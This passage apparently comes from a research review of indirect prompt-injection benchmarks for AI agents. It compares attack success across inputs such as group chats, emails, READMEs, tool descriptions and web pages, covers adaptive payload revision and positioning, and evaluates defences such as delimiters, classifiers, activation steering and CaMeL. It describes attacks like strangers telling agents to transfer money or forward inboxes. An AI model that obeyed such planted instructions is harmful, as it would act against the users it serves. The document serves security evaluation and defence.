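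The evidence for a real reduction is stronger with GPT-4o mini, whose attack success rate in the old harness was 46.5%. Only 18.9% of those successful attacks worked again in Claude Code, so about 70% of the attacks that had failed would have to succeed there to keep the overall rate the same, which seems unlikely. However, GPT-4o mini also completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in these replays, compared with 62.6% under attack in the main benchmark. It may have failed at the attacker's tasks because it struggled to use its tools.

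Some of the drop may also be due to chance. In the Arena, attacks did not always work a second time, even against the model they had first worked against. Repeating the INFUSE attacks in Mini-SWE-Agent would show how many succeed again when nothing changes, and that rate would be a fairer baseline for the 22.4% than 100%. Nguyen and colleagues say that the replays do not give an absolute success rate for either harness.

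### Strangers in the group chat

LivePI includes the harness in its threat model. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a real server, with working email, chat and web access and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. They tested five models, one at a time. The table shows how many attacks succeeded through each input, with the three group chats (WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack) combined.

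| Input | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Email | 50 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Local document | 50 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 25 | 15 |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Repository links | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All inputs | 169 | 18 | 28 | 46 | 47 | 50 |

Every group-chat attack succeeded against every model. The attacker was another member of the group, who mentioned the agent by name and asked it to do something harmful, such as transfer money or forward a summary of the owner's inbox. The attacks needed no prior request from the owner, and they worked even when the attacker's account had never been linked to the agent and could not message it privately.

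Zhao and colleagues found a likely reason in OpenClaw's code. The harness added group messages to the context with the role "user", the same role as the owner's requests. It gave emails and web pages a separate role for tool results, so a stranger's request was presented as an instruction to follow only when it came through a group chat. OpenClaw's separate rules reserved some tools for the owner but did not prevent the attacks.

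The researchers call the role one principal cause, so there may be others. Unlike the other attacks, chat attacks also used a plain request, and an agent in a group chat is there to answer requests. Still, a harness could label each message with its sender and check that person's authority before acting, and no change of model in this test had the same effect.

The results in the other rows also depend on details of the set-up. In the document test, the user tells the agent to open a to-do list and "complete the items in order", and the attacker's instruction is in the list. The user has arguably given the list's author some authority, as with the to-do list that an attacker can edit in the example from He and colleagues. In the tutorial test, the user also tells the agent to follow the steps on the page, yet four of the five models never carried out the attacker's instruction. In the email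 test, the user asks for replies to the five most recent emails, so the agent is certain to open the attacker's message. The user's request therefore changes along with the input, and only an experiment that holds everything else fixed can separate their effects.

In repository-link attacks, the attacker hides malicious code in a software package, and the code runs when the agent installs or imports it. The model does not have to obey any planted text. These attacks succeeded in all four cases against four models and in two of the four cases against Claude Opus 4.6, but four cases are too few to estimate a precise rate.

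### How the mix of inputs sets the headline

A benchmark's overall success rate is the average of the success rates for each input, weighted by the number of cases. An input with n of the N cases and a success rate of r contributes (n/N)·r to the total. In LivePI, the 15 group-chat cases make up 8.9% of the benchmark and all succeeded against every model, so they add 8.9 percentage points to each model's overall rate.

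Group chat accounts for most of Claude Opus 4.6's total. Excluding it lowers the model's overall rate from 10.7% (18 of 169) to 1.9% (3 of 154). The same exclusion lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 29.6% to 22.7%. The next table compares the published totals with two other ways of weighting the same results.

| Weighting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
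| All 169 cases, as published | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Without group chat (154 cases) | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| Equal weight for each of the seven inputs | 50.3% | 59.7% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack as three separate inputs, as LivePI's own list does. Claude Opus 4.6 can therefore score anywhere from 1.9% to 50.3% on identical runs. Each total is correct but describes a different deployment. The published total mainly reflects how many attack techniques suited each input. Email, the document and the tutorial each had ten techniques for each of five goals, while each chat had one.

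The five models rank in the same order in all three rows, but the gaps between them vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro's published rate is about three times that of Claude Opus 4.6, and almost twelve times when group chat is excluded. Choosing Claude would therefore benefit a company that never puts its agent in a group chat much more than the published totals suggest, while a company that uses group chat would see almost no benefit until it fixed the harness.

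The email row is the most relevant to the office assistant's inbox, and the models rank differently there. Attacks succeed most often against GPT-5.3-Codex (20%), compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. With 50 cases per model, the difference between 10 successes and 6 could easily be chance. The row is also limited because Zhao and colleagues picked their ten reusable techniques from 77 after pilot runs, and because the attacker does not revise an email that fails.

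The best way to use a benchmark like this is to weight the rate for each input to match one's own deployment. A company could base the weights on how often outsiders can reach each input and how often the assistant reads it. This requires a benchmark that reports results by input. INFUSE records how the agent came across each piece of text, but its main results are by model, task and type of harm, so readers can't easily reweight them.

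### What feedback adds

An attacker who can write to only one web page may still get many attempts. In their work on BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues measured how much this helps by running injections from the benchmark against seven agents on 1,024 tasks. If an injection failed, software revised it and tried again, up to 64 attempts in total.

The attacker could change the injection's wording, formatting and position on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. Before each attempt, the software reset the test environment to the same starting point. After a failure, it reported which parts of the goal the attack had missed. A second model then read the record of the agent's actions and suggested why the attack had failed, and a third wrote a new version of the injection.

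| Agent's model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Goals that change only the answer | Goals that change something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 97.00% | 91.41% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 96.86% | 90.03% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 98.00% | 82.13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 96.86% | 83.51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 86.00% | 59.45% |
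| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 40.57% | 7.90% |

The last two columns divide the results after revision by the attacker's goal, which is either only to distort the agent's answer or to change something outside the answer, such as a file or a message. Attacks of the second kind succeeded far less often against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. An attacker would therefore find it easier to make the office assistant mislead the employee about a contract than to make it send an email, at least with these two models.

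The original injections would also be a poor guide for choosing a model. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look almost equally safe against them, at 0.49% and 0.59%, but after the injections are revised, their rates are 65% and 95%. Claude Sonnet 5 starts with a higher rate than either but ends with the lowest of all seven models.

Some of the increase could come from having 64 chances, with or without feedback. If an attack succeeds with average probability p, repeating it k times gives at least one success with a probability of no more than

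1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

assuming that the attempts are independent. For Kimi K2, with p = 0.59% and k = 64, this limit is about 31%. Its actual rate was 95%, so revising the payload must have made a large difference. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which started at 4%, the limit is about 93%, almost the same as the measured rate. Plain repetition probably would not get that far, because a payload that fails once on a given task will often fail again, but the formula can't rule it out.

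BrowseSafe++ and the Arena also count successes differently. The Arena's 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, while the 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5 in BrowseSafe++ is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 64 attempts succeeded. The Arena's per-scenario rate for Claude Opus 4.5, 35%, is more comparable, although participants often made far more than 64 attempts per scenario.

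Few real attackers would have all the powers in this experiment. Someone who posts a comment can rewrite it but can't move it to another part of the page. Comments and similar user-written blocks hold about a quarter of the injections in BrowseSafe++. A website's owner can put text anywhere on the page and may be able to see which links an agent follows, but can't read the agent's record of its work or reset the employee's computer. To get that much feedback, an attacker would need a copy of the agent to practise on. Getting a copy is realistic for a product anyone can buy, but harder for an assistant a company built for itself.

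An attacker practicing on a copy would not need many attempts. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attack succeeded on 79% of tasks within eight attempts. When Chen and colleagues put a detector in front of the agent, the success rate was 60% after eight attempts and 84% after 64. The specification for the office assistant's inbox allows 20 attempts, but the attacker's only feedback is any email the assistant sends them. A test that replays old payloads once would probably understate what this attacker can do, while one that shows the attacker every step of the agent's work would overstate it.

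## Does the same attack work equally well through a different input?

Zhao and colleagues linked LivePI's group-chat results partly to message roles, but the payload and the user's request also differed between inputs. Researchers can compare inputs more cleanly by putting the same payload in each one and keeping everything else the same.

### A tool's output and its description

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares two inputs that a tool's publisher controls, the tool's output and its description. The researchers ran 13 models on AgentDojo's four sets of tasks and gave each agent a tool that the attacker controlled. They added exactly the same payload to the end of the tool's output in one condition and to the end of its description in the other. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the harness and the program that checked for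 success stayed the same.

The table gives each model's attack success rate, averaged over the four sets of tasks.

| Model | Payload in the tool output | Payload in the tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% |
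| GPT-4o mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral Small | 32.0% | 33.7% |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |

Neither tool outputs nor tool descriptions are the more dangerous input for every model. A company choosing between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 would pick Gemini 3 Flash if it tested only tool outputs, but GPT-4.1 if it tested only tool descriptions.

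Sakib and colleagues count how often this happens. Let d be a model's success rate for tool outputs and s its rate for tool descriptions. Two models a and b form a reversed pair if

dₐ − d_b and sₐ − s_b have opposite signs.

For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1, the differences are 8.8 − 54.9 = −46.1 and 74.6 − 6.8 = +67.8, so the pair reverses. Of the 78 possible pairs among the thirteen models, 35 (44.9%) reverse.

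### How much do the reversals show?

If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of all pairs of models would reverse by chance. Here 44.9% did, so a model's rank on tool outputs barely predicts its rank on tool descriptions, at least for these 13 models.

Some of the reversals mean little, though. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small differ by 0.3 percentage points on tool outputs, so a few different results would have changed their order. The natural baseline would be how many pairs switch places when the same input is tested twice, but Sakib and colleagues did not report it. When they resampled the tasks, the share of reversed pairs had a 95% interval of 39.7% to 52.6%, which does not account for chance in the choice of models.

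In 18 of the reversals, the two models differ by at least ten points on both inputs, and 13 of those 18 involve Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4. Without those two models, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs reverse (34.5%), but only five of them differ by at least ten points on both inputs. The ranking on tool outputs is therefore a fair guide to the ranking on the other input for many pairs, but a very bad one for a few models.

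The same two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, account for most of the risk that a test of tool outputs misses. The higher of the two rates for each model and set of tasks averages 46.5%, compared with 37.5% for tool outputs alone. Without those two models, the gap shrinks from 9.1 points to 2.1.

Sakib and colleagues also tested whether a model's weaker input stays the same across kinds of task. For each model, they picked the input where attacks succeeded more often on three sets of tasks, then checked that choice on the fourth. The choice was right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%). Always picking the tool output would have been right in 34 (65.4%), counting ties as tool output. The improvement comes entirely from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, where the method was right all eight times. For the other eleven models, it was right 32 times out of 44, slightly worse than always picking the tool output,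 and it was wrong all four times for Qwen3-32B.

Knowing which company makes a model doesn't help predict its weaker input either. When the researchers predicted a model's weaker input from other companies' models, the attacks they chose succeeded 30.5% of the time, less often than if they had always used tool outputs.

### What else changes when the payload moves

A model always receives a tool's description, but it receives the tool's output only if it calls the tool. Sakib and colleagues don't report how often that happened. A model that rarely called the attacker's tool would have a low attack rate on tool outputs even if it followed every malicious instruction it received. This might explain part of the low rates for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. It can't explain GPT-4.1's rate of only 6.8% with poisoned descriptions, because GPT-4.1 received the description in every run.

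The payload's wording also suits tool descriptions better than tool outputs. It presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must do before using the tool, but the agent reads the output only after using it. A payload that imitated a user message might have worked better in tool outputs than in descriptions.

The researchers varied the payload only in tool descriptions, and only for models that were vulnerable there. The full version succeeded 42.2% of the time. Removing any one of its four persuasive elements raised the rate to between 46.7% and 58.3%, and the bare instruction succeeded 21.7% of the time. So the attack doesn't depend on one phrase. It is still unknown whether a different kind of payload would change which input each model is more vulnerable through.

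Which input a model is more vulnerable to can change with the test. A small replication outside AgentDojo tested four models on four simple scenarios, five times per input. As in AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Flash followed injected instructions only when they were in the tool description (100% of the time, against 0% for the tool output), and GPT-4.1 followed them more often in the output (100%, against 50% for the description). But Llama 3.3, which had been much more vulnerable to tool outputs in AgentDojo, followed them 75% of the time in the description and 25% of the time in the output.

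### One payload in 36 places

Guo and colleagues tested a fixed payload in many more inputs. They built 30 long tasks, ten each for coding, everyday tool use and workplace applications, by combining or extending tasks from existing benchmarks. The agents encountered 36 different inputs in these tasks, including source files, reviews, calendar events and Slack messages. The team tested 24 attacker goals, placing the payload at the start, middle and end of the inputs, and used programs to check whether each attack worked.

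In the best-known result, GPT-5.4, acting as a coding agent, followed the payload 2.6 times as often when it was in a README or TODO file as when it was in a code or data file. README files usually explain a project to newcomers, and TODO files list remaining work. The table shows the success rates for six of the seven coding goals, counting only runs in which the agent read the payload.

| Location | List all files | Write unsafe database code | Copy the account file | Write biased code | Add a harmful shortcut | Delete the account file |
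|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the command tool | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Code files | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Data files | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

The seventh goal, visiting a risky website and following its instructions, never succeeded through any of the files.

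Nearly all of the 2.6-fold difference comes from the first two goals. Across the other five, the average success rate is about 2% for README and TODO files and 3% for code and data files. A README might well include instructions to list a project's files or add a function that queries a database, but it is unlikely to include instructions to delete the system's list of accounts. GPT-5.4 may therefore follow instructions in README and TODO files only when they look like ordinary project work.

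The user's request may also have contributed to this difference. Every coding task began with an instruction to look around the project and skim the relevant files, including "any setup, requirements, or documentation". This in effect recommended the README as a source of guidance, but not the data files. Without that instruction, an agent might treat the two more alike.

The first row agrees with Sakib and colleagues' test, in which GPT-5.4 was also more vulnerable through tool descriptions than through tool outputs. In the first row, however, the description belonged to the tool the agent uses to run commands. An outsider can seldom write to that description, so the result is better evidence of how the model treats descriptions than of a likely attack.

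In the everyday tasks, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare inputs that an office assistant would also read. On average, the attack succeeded about 61% of the time through web pages and reviews, and 28% through email. However, the email category contained only one message, a fake Facebook notification, and a message from a known supplier might succeed more or less often.

### Differences between agents

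The inputs that worked best for attacking one agent did not always work best on another. In the everyday tasks, GPT-4o was most vulnerable through web pages, reviews and local files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable through cloud documents and calendar events. The agents also differed greatly in how often they followed the payload overall.

| Agent's model | Coding | Workplace applications | Everyday tools |
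|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 43.6% |

This payload failed nearly everywhere against GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models, leaving too few successes to show whether those models treat all inputs alike. The detailed comparison of everyday inputs therefore relies on GPT-4o, by far the oldest model in the table.

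A better payload can reveal weaknesses that a standard one misses. Guo and colleagues trained a small model against GPT-4o to write and place payloads, then tested its attacks on GPT-5.4 in everyday tasks. The attacks succeeded in 10 of 30 test cases, while three standard payloads in the same places never succeeded.

The team also measured how much an attacker gains from choosing a better input and writing a better payload. They started with a standard payload in a random input, moved it to the type of input that had worked best in training, and then improved the wording. All these figures are for GPT-4o.

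| Test cases | Random input, standard wording | Better input, standard wording | Better input, improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacker goals | 25.6% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| New user tasks | 38.8% | 77.1% | 81.8% |

The attack's wording helped more than its placement for new goals (28 points versus 9), but placement helped much more for new tasks (38 points versus 5).

The best place for an attack is also hard to guess in advance. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose a place for each task and compared its choices with a fixed ranking based on earlier results. In everyday tasks, with one attempt allowed, attacks succeeded 53% of the time using the fixed ranking and 42% of the time using GPT-5.4's choices. In the other tasks, neither method was consistently better. A tester who relies on a model to choose which inputs to try may miss the most vulnerable one.

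### When the agent never reads the payload

Most of Guo and colleagues' figures are conditional attack success rates, which count only the runs in which the agent read the payload. If an unread payload can't succeed, then

overall ASR = P(read) × P(success | read).

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show why both factors matter. It opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its coding runs, but opened code and data files in 77% to 88%. Its average conditional rate in coding was 67%. If that rate applied to every file, an attack through the README would succeed in at most about 3% of runs (0.05 × 0.67), while an attack through a file opened in 80% of runs would succeed in about 54%. Even if Gemini followed every README payload it read, the attack would succeed in under 5% of runs.

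The conditional rate for those README files is also very uncertain. Ten tasks, seven goals and three positions make 210 combinations, so if the team ran each one once, Gemini read the payload in about ten runs or fewer. Those runs may also be unusual. For example, an agent might open the README only when a task confuses it, and it might be easier to mislead then.

The overall rate applies only while people use the agent in the same way. If a user asks Gemini to follow the setup steps in the README, it will almost certainly open the file, so the conditional rate is the better estimate.

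In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 20 tasks that each needed three tool calls, and placed the payload in the output of the first, second or third tool. Whether the payload was delivered explains much of this small study's striking result. The conditional rates below are calculated from his counts.

| Payload in the output of | Runs in which the agent read it | Successful attacks | Overall rate (20 runs) | Conditional rate |
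|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second tool | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third tool | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth tool | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth tool | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The overall rate fell by two thirds between the first and second tools because the agent often finished before it reached the second. The conditional rate hardly changed. The later conditional rates come from seven runs or fewer, too few to show whether the model became more resistant. When Rashidi repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, no attack succeeded at any point.

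An overall success rate can also fall because the agent reads the payload and ignores it. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, which tested one open model, GPT-OSS-120B. When they moved a payload in a source file from the second level of folders to the third, the success rate dropped from 38% to 24%. The agent still obeyed about 40% of the payloads it read but opened fewer of the files.

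They also put a payload in the README of each of 100 real projects. Attacks succeeded in 44.0% of sessions on the projects with the simplest structure and 26.5% on the most complex. The agent opened the README nearly as often in both groups (92% and 86%), but after opening it, the agent followed the payload less often in the complex projects (31%, compared with 48%). The researchers did not assign the structure at random, so another difference between the projects may explain the gap.

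### Ignored or refused

An agent that reads a payload but doesn't carry it out may openly refuse or silently ignore it. In the everyday tasks, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o silently ignored the payload in 81.3% of failed attacks, explicitly refused in 0.7%, and tried to carry out the attack but made a mistake in the remaining 18.0%. GPT-5.4 ignored the payload in 66.8% of failed attacks and refused in 33.2%.

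If the office assistant ignores an instruction in the supplier's email and drafts a normal reply, the employee gets no warning that someone tried to attack the assistant. Monitoring agents only for refusals would have missed most of the failed attacks in this experiment.

Agents don't ignore attacks in every setup. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 runs on a different harness. By one of its two scoring methods, 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, the payload reached the model, but the agent neither explicitly refused nor completed any of the attack. The payloads, models and scoring all differed from those of Guo and colleagues, so the two results don't show which of these differences leads an agent to refuse explicitly.

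The model's silence also doesn't show why the attack failed. The model may have recognised the attack without mentioning it, or it may have treated the text as irrelevant. In one run by Korgul and colleagues, GPT-5 scrolled past a fake policy notice four times and told the user that no review mentioned a discount code. On another task, the same model clicked a planted button without giving a reason.

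### Start, middle or end

Guo and colleagues also compared positions within an input. The table gives conditional rates for GPT-5.4 in the first two rows and GPT-4o in the third.

| Tasks | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workplace applications | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Everyday tools | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

Text at the end had the highest rate in all three rows, although the difference in coding is too small to mean much. Guo and colleagues suggest that text at the end has more influence because the model reads it just before deciding what to do. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports a similar pattern within tool outputs, where payloads in later fields succeeded more often than those in earlier ones.

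Day and colleagues found that the most effective position depended on how the payload was formatted. When the payload was a plain instruction in a README, the agent obeyed 8% of the payloads it read at the start, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. When the same instruction was formatted to look like a system message, the rates were 6%, 7% and 20%. In its written reasoning, the agent described the formatted version as system instructions. The researchers suggest that an agent that has read most of a README treats a plain command near the end as more description, while a fake system message there seems to start something new.

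The success rates in that study vary a lot with the set-up, so the comparison between positions is more useful than any single figure. In another experiment on the same ten projects, for example, an attack through the README succeeded in 25.7% of sessions.

*ToolHazard* reports that payloads the agent could encounter earlier in a task succeeded more often, the opposite of what we would expect if recent text had more influence in general. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of order directly with GPT-5.4, using one workplace task with four inputs and rewriting the request so that the agent would read them in each of the 24 possible orders. Over 1,440 runs, the conditional rate was 6.8% when the agent read the poisoned input first, then 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it came second, third and fourth. The margins of error overlap, so there is no clear effect of order.

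The same runs gave success rates of 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence (a company wiki) and 1.4% for Jira (a task tracker). Guo and colleagues conclude that the input matters more than the reading order. The rates varied by 5.5 points across inputs and 3.3 points across reading orders, but the margins of error overlap in both cases. With so few successful attacks, the experiment is weak evidence for either effect.

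### Four places on one website

Korgul and colleagues placed their payloads in different parts of a copy of LinkedIn. The user asked the agent to find out whether a job candidate could legally work in the European Union. In half the tests, the user also told the agent to check the candidate's "About" section. The table gives the combined results for three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

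| Location of the payload | User names the "About" section | User names no section |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's post in the main feed | 1% | 4% |
| The candidate's post in the main feed | 7% | 9% |
| "About" section of the profile | 59% | 52% |
| Recommendations on the profile | 20% | 29% |

These percentages are hard to rely on because a separate breakdown in the same paper puts each model's success rate in the "About" section between 16% and 30%, which can't average to 52% or 59%. Both sets of figures rank the "About" section first overall, but for DeepSeek-R1 the recommendations worked better when the user named no section (28%, compared with 20%).

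The experiment also does not separate the effect of the section from the effect of the task. The user asks about the candidate's right to work, which candidates usually state in the "About" section, so the agent has a reason to open that section, read it closely and believe that a button there leads to the answer. Korgul and colleagues did not report how often the agents read each payload, so the rates in the feed might be low because agents skipped the text or because they read and dismissed it. If the user asked about a candidate's recent posts instead, the feed might be the most dangerous place for a payload.

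The four places also differ in who can write to them. The most successful attack was in John Smith's "About" section, which he controls, so a job applicant could carry it out on a recruiter's agent. The attack in the random post, which a stranger could write, almost never worked.

### Role, authority, recency or relevance?

Message roles can't explain all of these differences. A coding agent receives both a README and a data file as tool output, with the same role, yet GPT-5.4 treated them differently. Text in the four places on the LinkedIn copy also reached the agent in the same way. Roles may well matter when the payload moves from a tool's output to its description, but that move also changes when the payload reaches the agent and how likely it is to get there.

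The most effective input for an attack also varies by model, which a simple ranking of roles would not predict. In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable to attacks through tool outputs, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to attacks through tool descriptions. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that companies have trained newer models to distrust tool outputs but have trained them less on poisoned descriptions.

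There is better evidence that a text's apparent source matters. Ye and colleagues planted fake reasoning that led models to comply with harmful requests, apparently because it sounded like their own. When another model rewrote the text to keep the argument but remove the target model's style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although the text's role stayed the same. The fake system message that Day and colleagues put at the end of a README fits this pattern. A README's name and purpose may give it authority in a similar way, but Guo and colleagues inferred trust from the agents' behaviour and did not measure it inside the models.

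Recency explains at most part of the difference between inputs. Attacks placed at the end of an input often work better, but a change in wording can reverse this. Attacks that the agent reads later in a task have no clear advantage.

Payloads can succeed more often when they refer to the user's task. Korgul and colleagues kept payloads in the same place on two websites and changed at most a fifth of the words so that the payloads referred to the task. For example, they replaced "view this content" with a phrase about viewing the details of the event. The average success rate across six models rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar site and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food delivery site. They chose the two user tasks because those tasks were especially vulnerable, so the increase may be smaller elsewhere.

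None of these experiments separates the effect of the README's apparent authority from the effect of its relevance, because a README usually has both. An experiment could give some agents a file called "README" and others the same text in a file called "data", tell each agent to open its file, and test one payload that resembles project work and another that does not. If the name still made a difference for the same payload, authority would be the better explanation.

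A company can test its office assistant without settling this question first. Sakib and colleagues found that a short trial was usually enough to choose between their two inputs. They ran five attacks through each input, picked the one with more successes and used it for the remaining tasks. These attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for tool outputs alone and 46.5% for always choosing the better input. The assistant has eleven marked inputs, so a similar trial would take 55 runs per payload. The company should try at least two quite different payloads, because one may succeed through an input where the other fails.

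## Do defences protect every input or only the one tested?

Published tests of defences usually put the payload in a tool's output. Sakib and colleagues tested three defences that come with AgentDojo by repeating their comparison of tool outputs and tool descriptions on the banking tasks with three models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed through the tool output | Attacks that succeed through the tool description | User tasks completed without an attack |
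|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Delimiters (markers around outside text) | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

A company that tested only tool outputs would conclude that repeating the user's request stops about two fifths of attacks. An attacker who publishes a tool, and so writes its description, would still succeed more than half the time. Repetition and delimiters are both applied to text that arrives while the agent is running, but the model receives tool descriptions before then.

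The tool filter withholds the descriptions of some tools from the model. It probably reached 0% on both inputs because it withheld the attacker's tool, which the model then couldn't call. Withholding tools wouldn't protect the office assistant from a malicious email, because the assistant needs the email tool to answer the employee. The software that chooses the tools also has to read their descriptions, and ToolHijacker showed that an attacker can write a description that gets their tool chosen in that kind of selection.

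The filter also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by 58%. The other changes in task completion may mean little. All four completion rates are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 runs per row. If so, the apparent benefit of repeating the request comes from four runs.

These three models are also unusual because, without a defence, they were far more vulnerable through tool descriptions than through tool outputs, while the full set of 13 models was slightly more vulnerable through outputs. The gap would pose less risk to a company that uses a model like GPT-4.1, which rarely obeyed poisoned descriptions.

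### Instructions, markers and filters

Nguyen and colleagues tested five defences on part of INFUSE, their benchmark for command-line agents. The table gives the average attack success rate over five models.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions | Tells the model to follow only the user's task, and reminds it after everything it reads | 14.3% |
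| Delimiters | Labels each piece of text with its type of source and warns against obeying it | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | Has a model rewrite the text as neutral information | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Has a safety classifier block text that looks malicious | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | The same, with another classifier | 44.0% |

The team chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, because a defence's benefit is measurable only where attacks succeed. Without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time across the whole benchmark, so the drop of 44 percentage points is not a reasonable estimate for ordinary use.

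The rows also cover slightly different tasks, because for four of the five models the team ran the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks. At least one of the other three tasks was much harder to attack than those seven, so the advantage of explicit instructions over the classifiers may be larger than it looks.

Explicit instructions cover everything the agent reads after it starts work. The harness puts the user's task in brackets and prompts the model to ignore instructions from anywhere else, including files and command output. This works only if the brackets contain only the user's own words. If the employee pastes part of a supplier's email into the request, the supplier's text ends up inside the brackets, and the harness prompts the model to follow it.

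INFUSE also can't show whether the defence works against attacks in tool descriptions. Its agent has a single built-in tool, which runs commands, so no outside publisher writes its description.

Delimiters more than halved the attack success rate here but made almost no difference in the banking test. INFUSE's version adds a warning after each piece of text, which may help, but the models, tasks and payloads also differed.

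The classifiers process the same text as the agent, but their developers built them to catch unsafe content in chats, and many INFUSE attacks look like routine maintenance. One is an instruction, like those in any project's documentation, to install an older package version that has a known security flaw.

Developers can also train the model itself to resist injections. Nguyen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, versions of Meta's Llama models with this extra training. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger one, on a different selection of tasks.

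Russinovich's CounterSteer leaves the model's weights alone and changes its internal activity as it reads. Russinovich compares runs in which a model follows a planted instruction with runs in which it doesn't, and finds a direction d in the model's activity that separates them. For each token in a tool output, the software then replaces the activity h at certain layers with

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖.

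Here α sets the strength of the change and σ adjusts it to the model's normal range. The rest of the formula keeps h the same length, so only its direction changes. Across five open models on AgentDojo, CounterSteer reduced the attack success rate from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%.

CounterSteer's coverage is unusually easy to determine because it changes only tokens that the harness has marked as tool output. If there are none, the model behaves exactly as it would without the defence. CounterSteer therefore doesn't alter payloads in tool descriptions or in conversation summaries that the harness adds as user messages. Leaving out tool descriptions is reasonable for a company that writes its own tools but not for one that connects to outside servers.

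Low attack success rates in tests with fixed payloads can also mislead. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) warns that defences that look strong in such tests routinely fail against attackers who adapt to them.

### Separating the plan from the data

The defences above are meant to make a model resist what it reads. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes and extends this design. Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to email Ana the notice period given in the supplier's latest message.

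1. A planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the message, extracts the notice period and emails it to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
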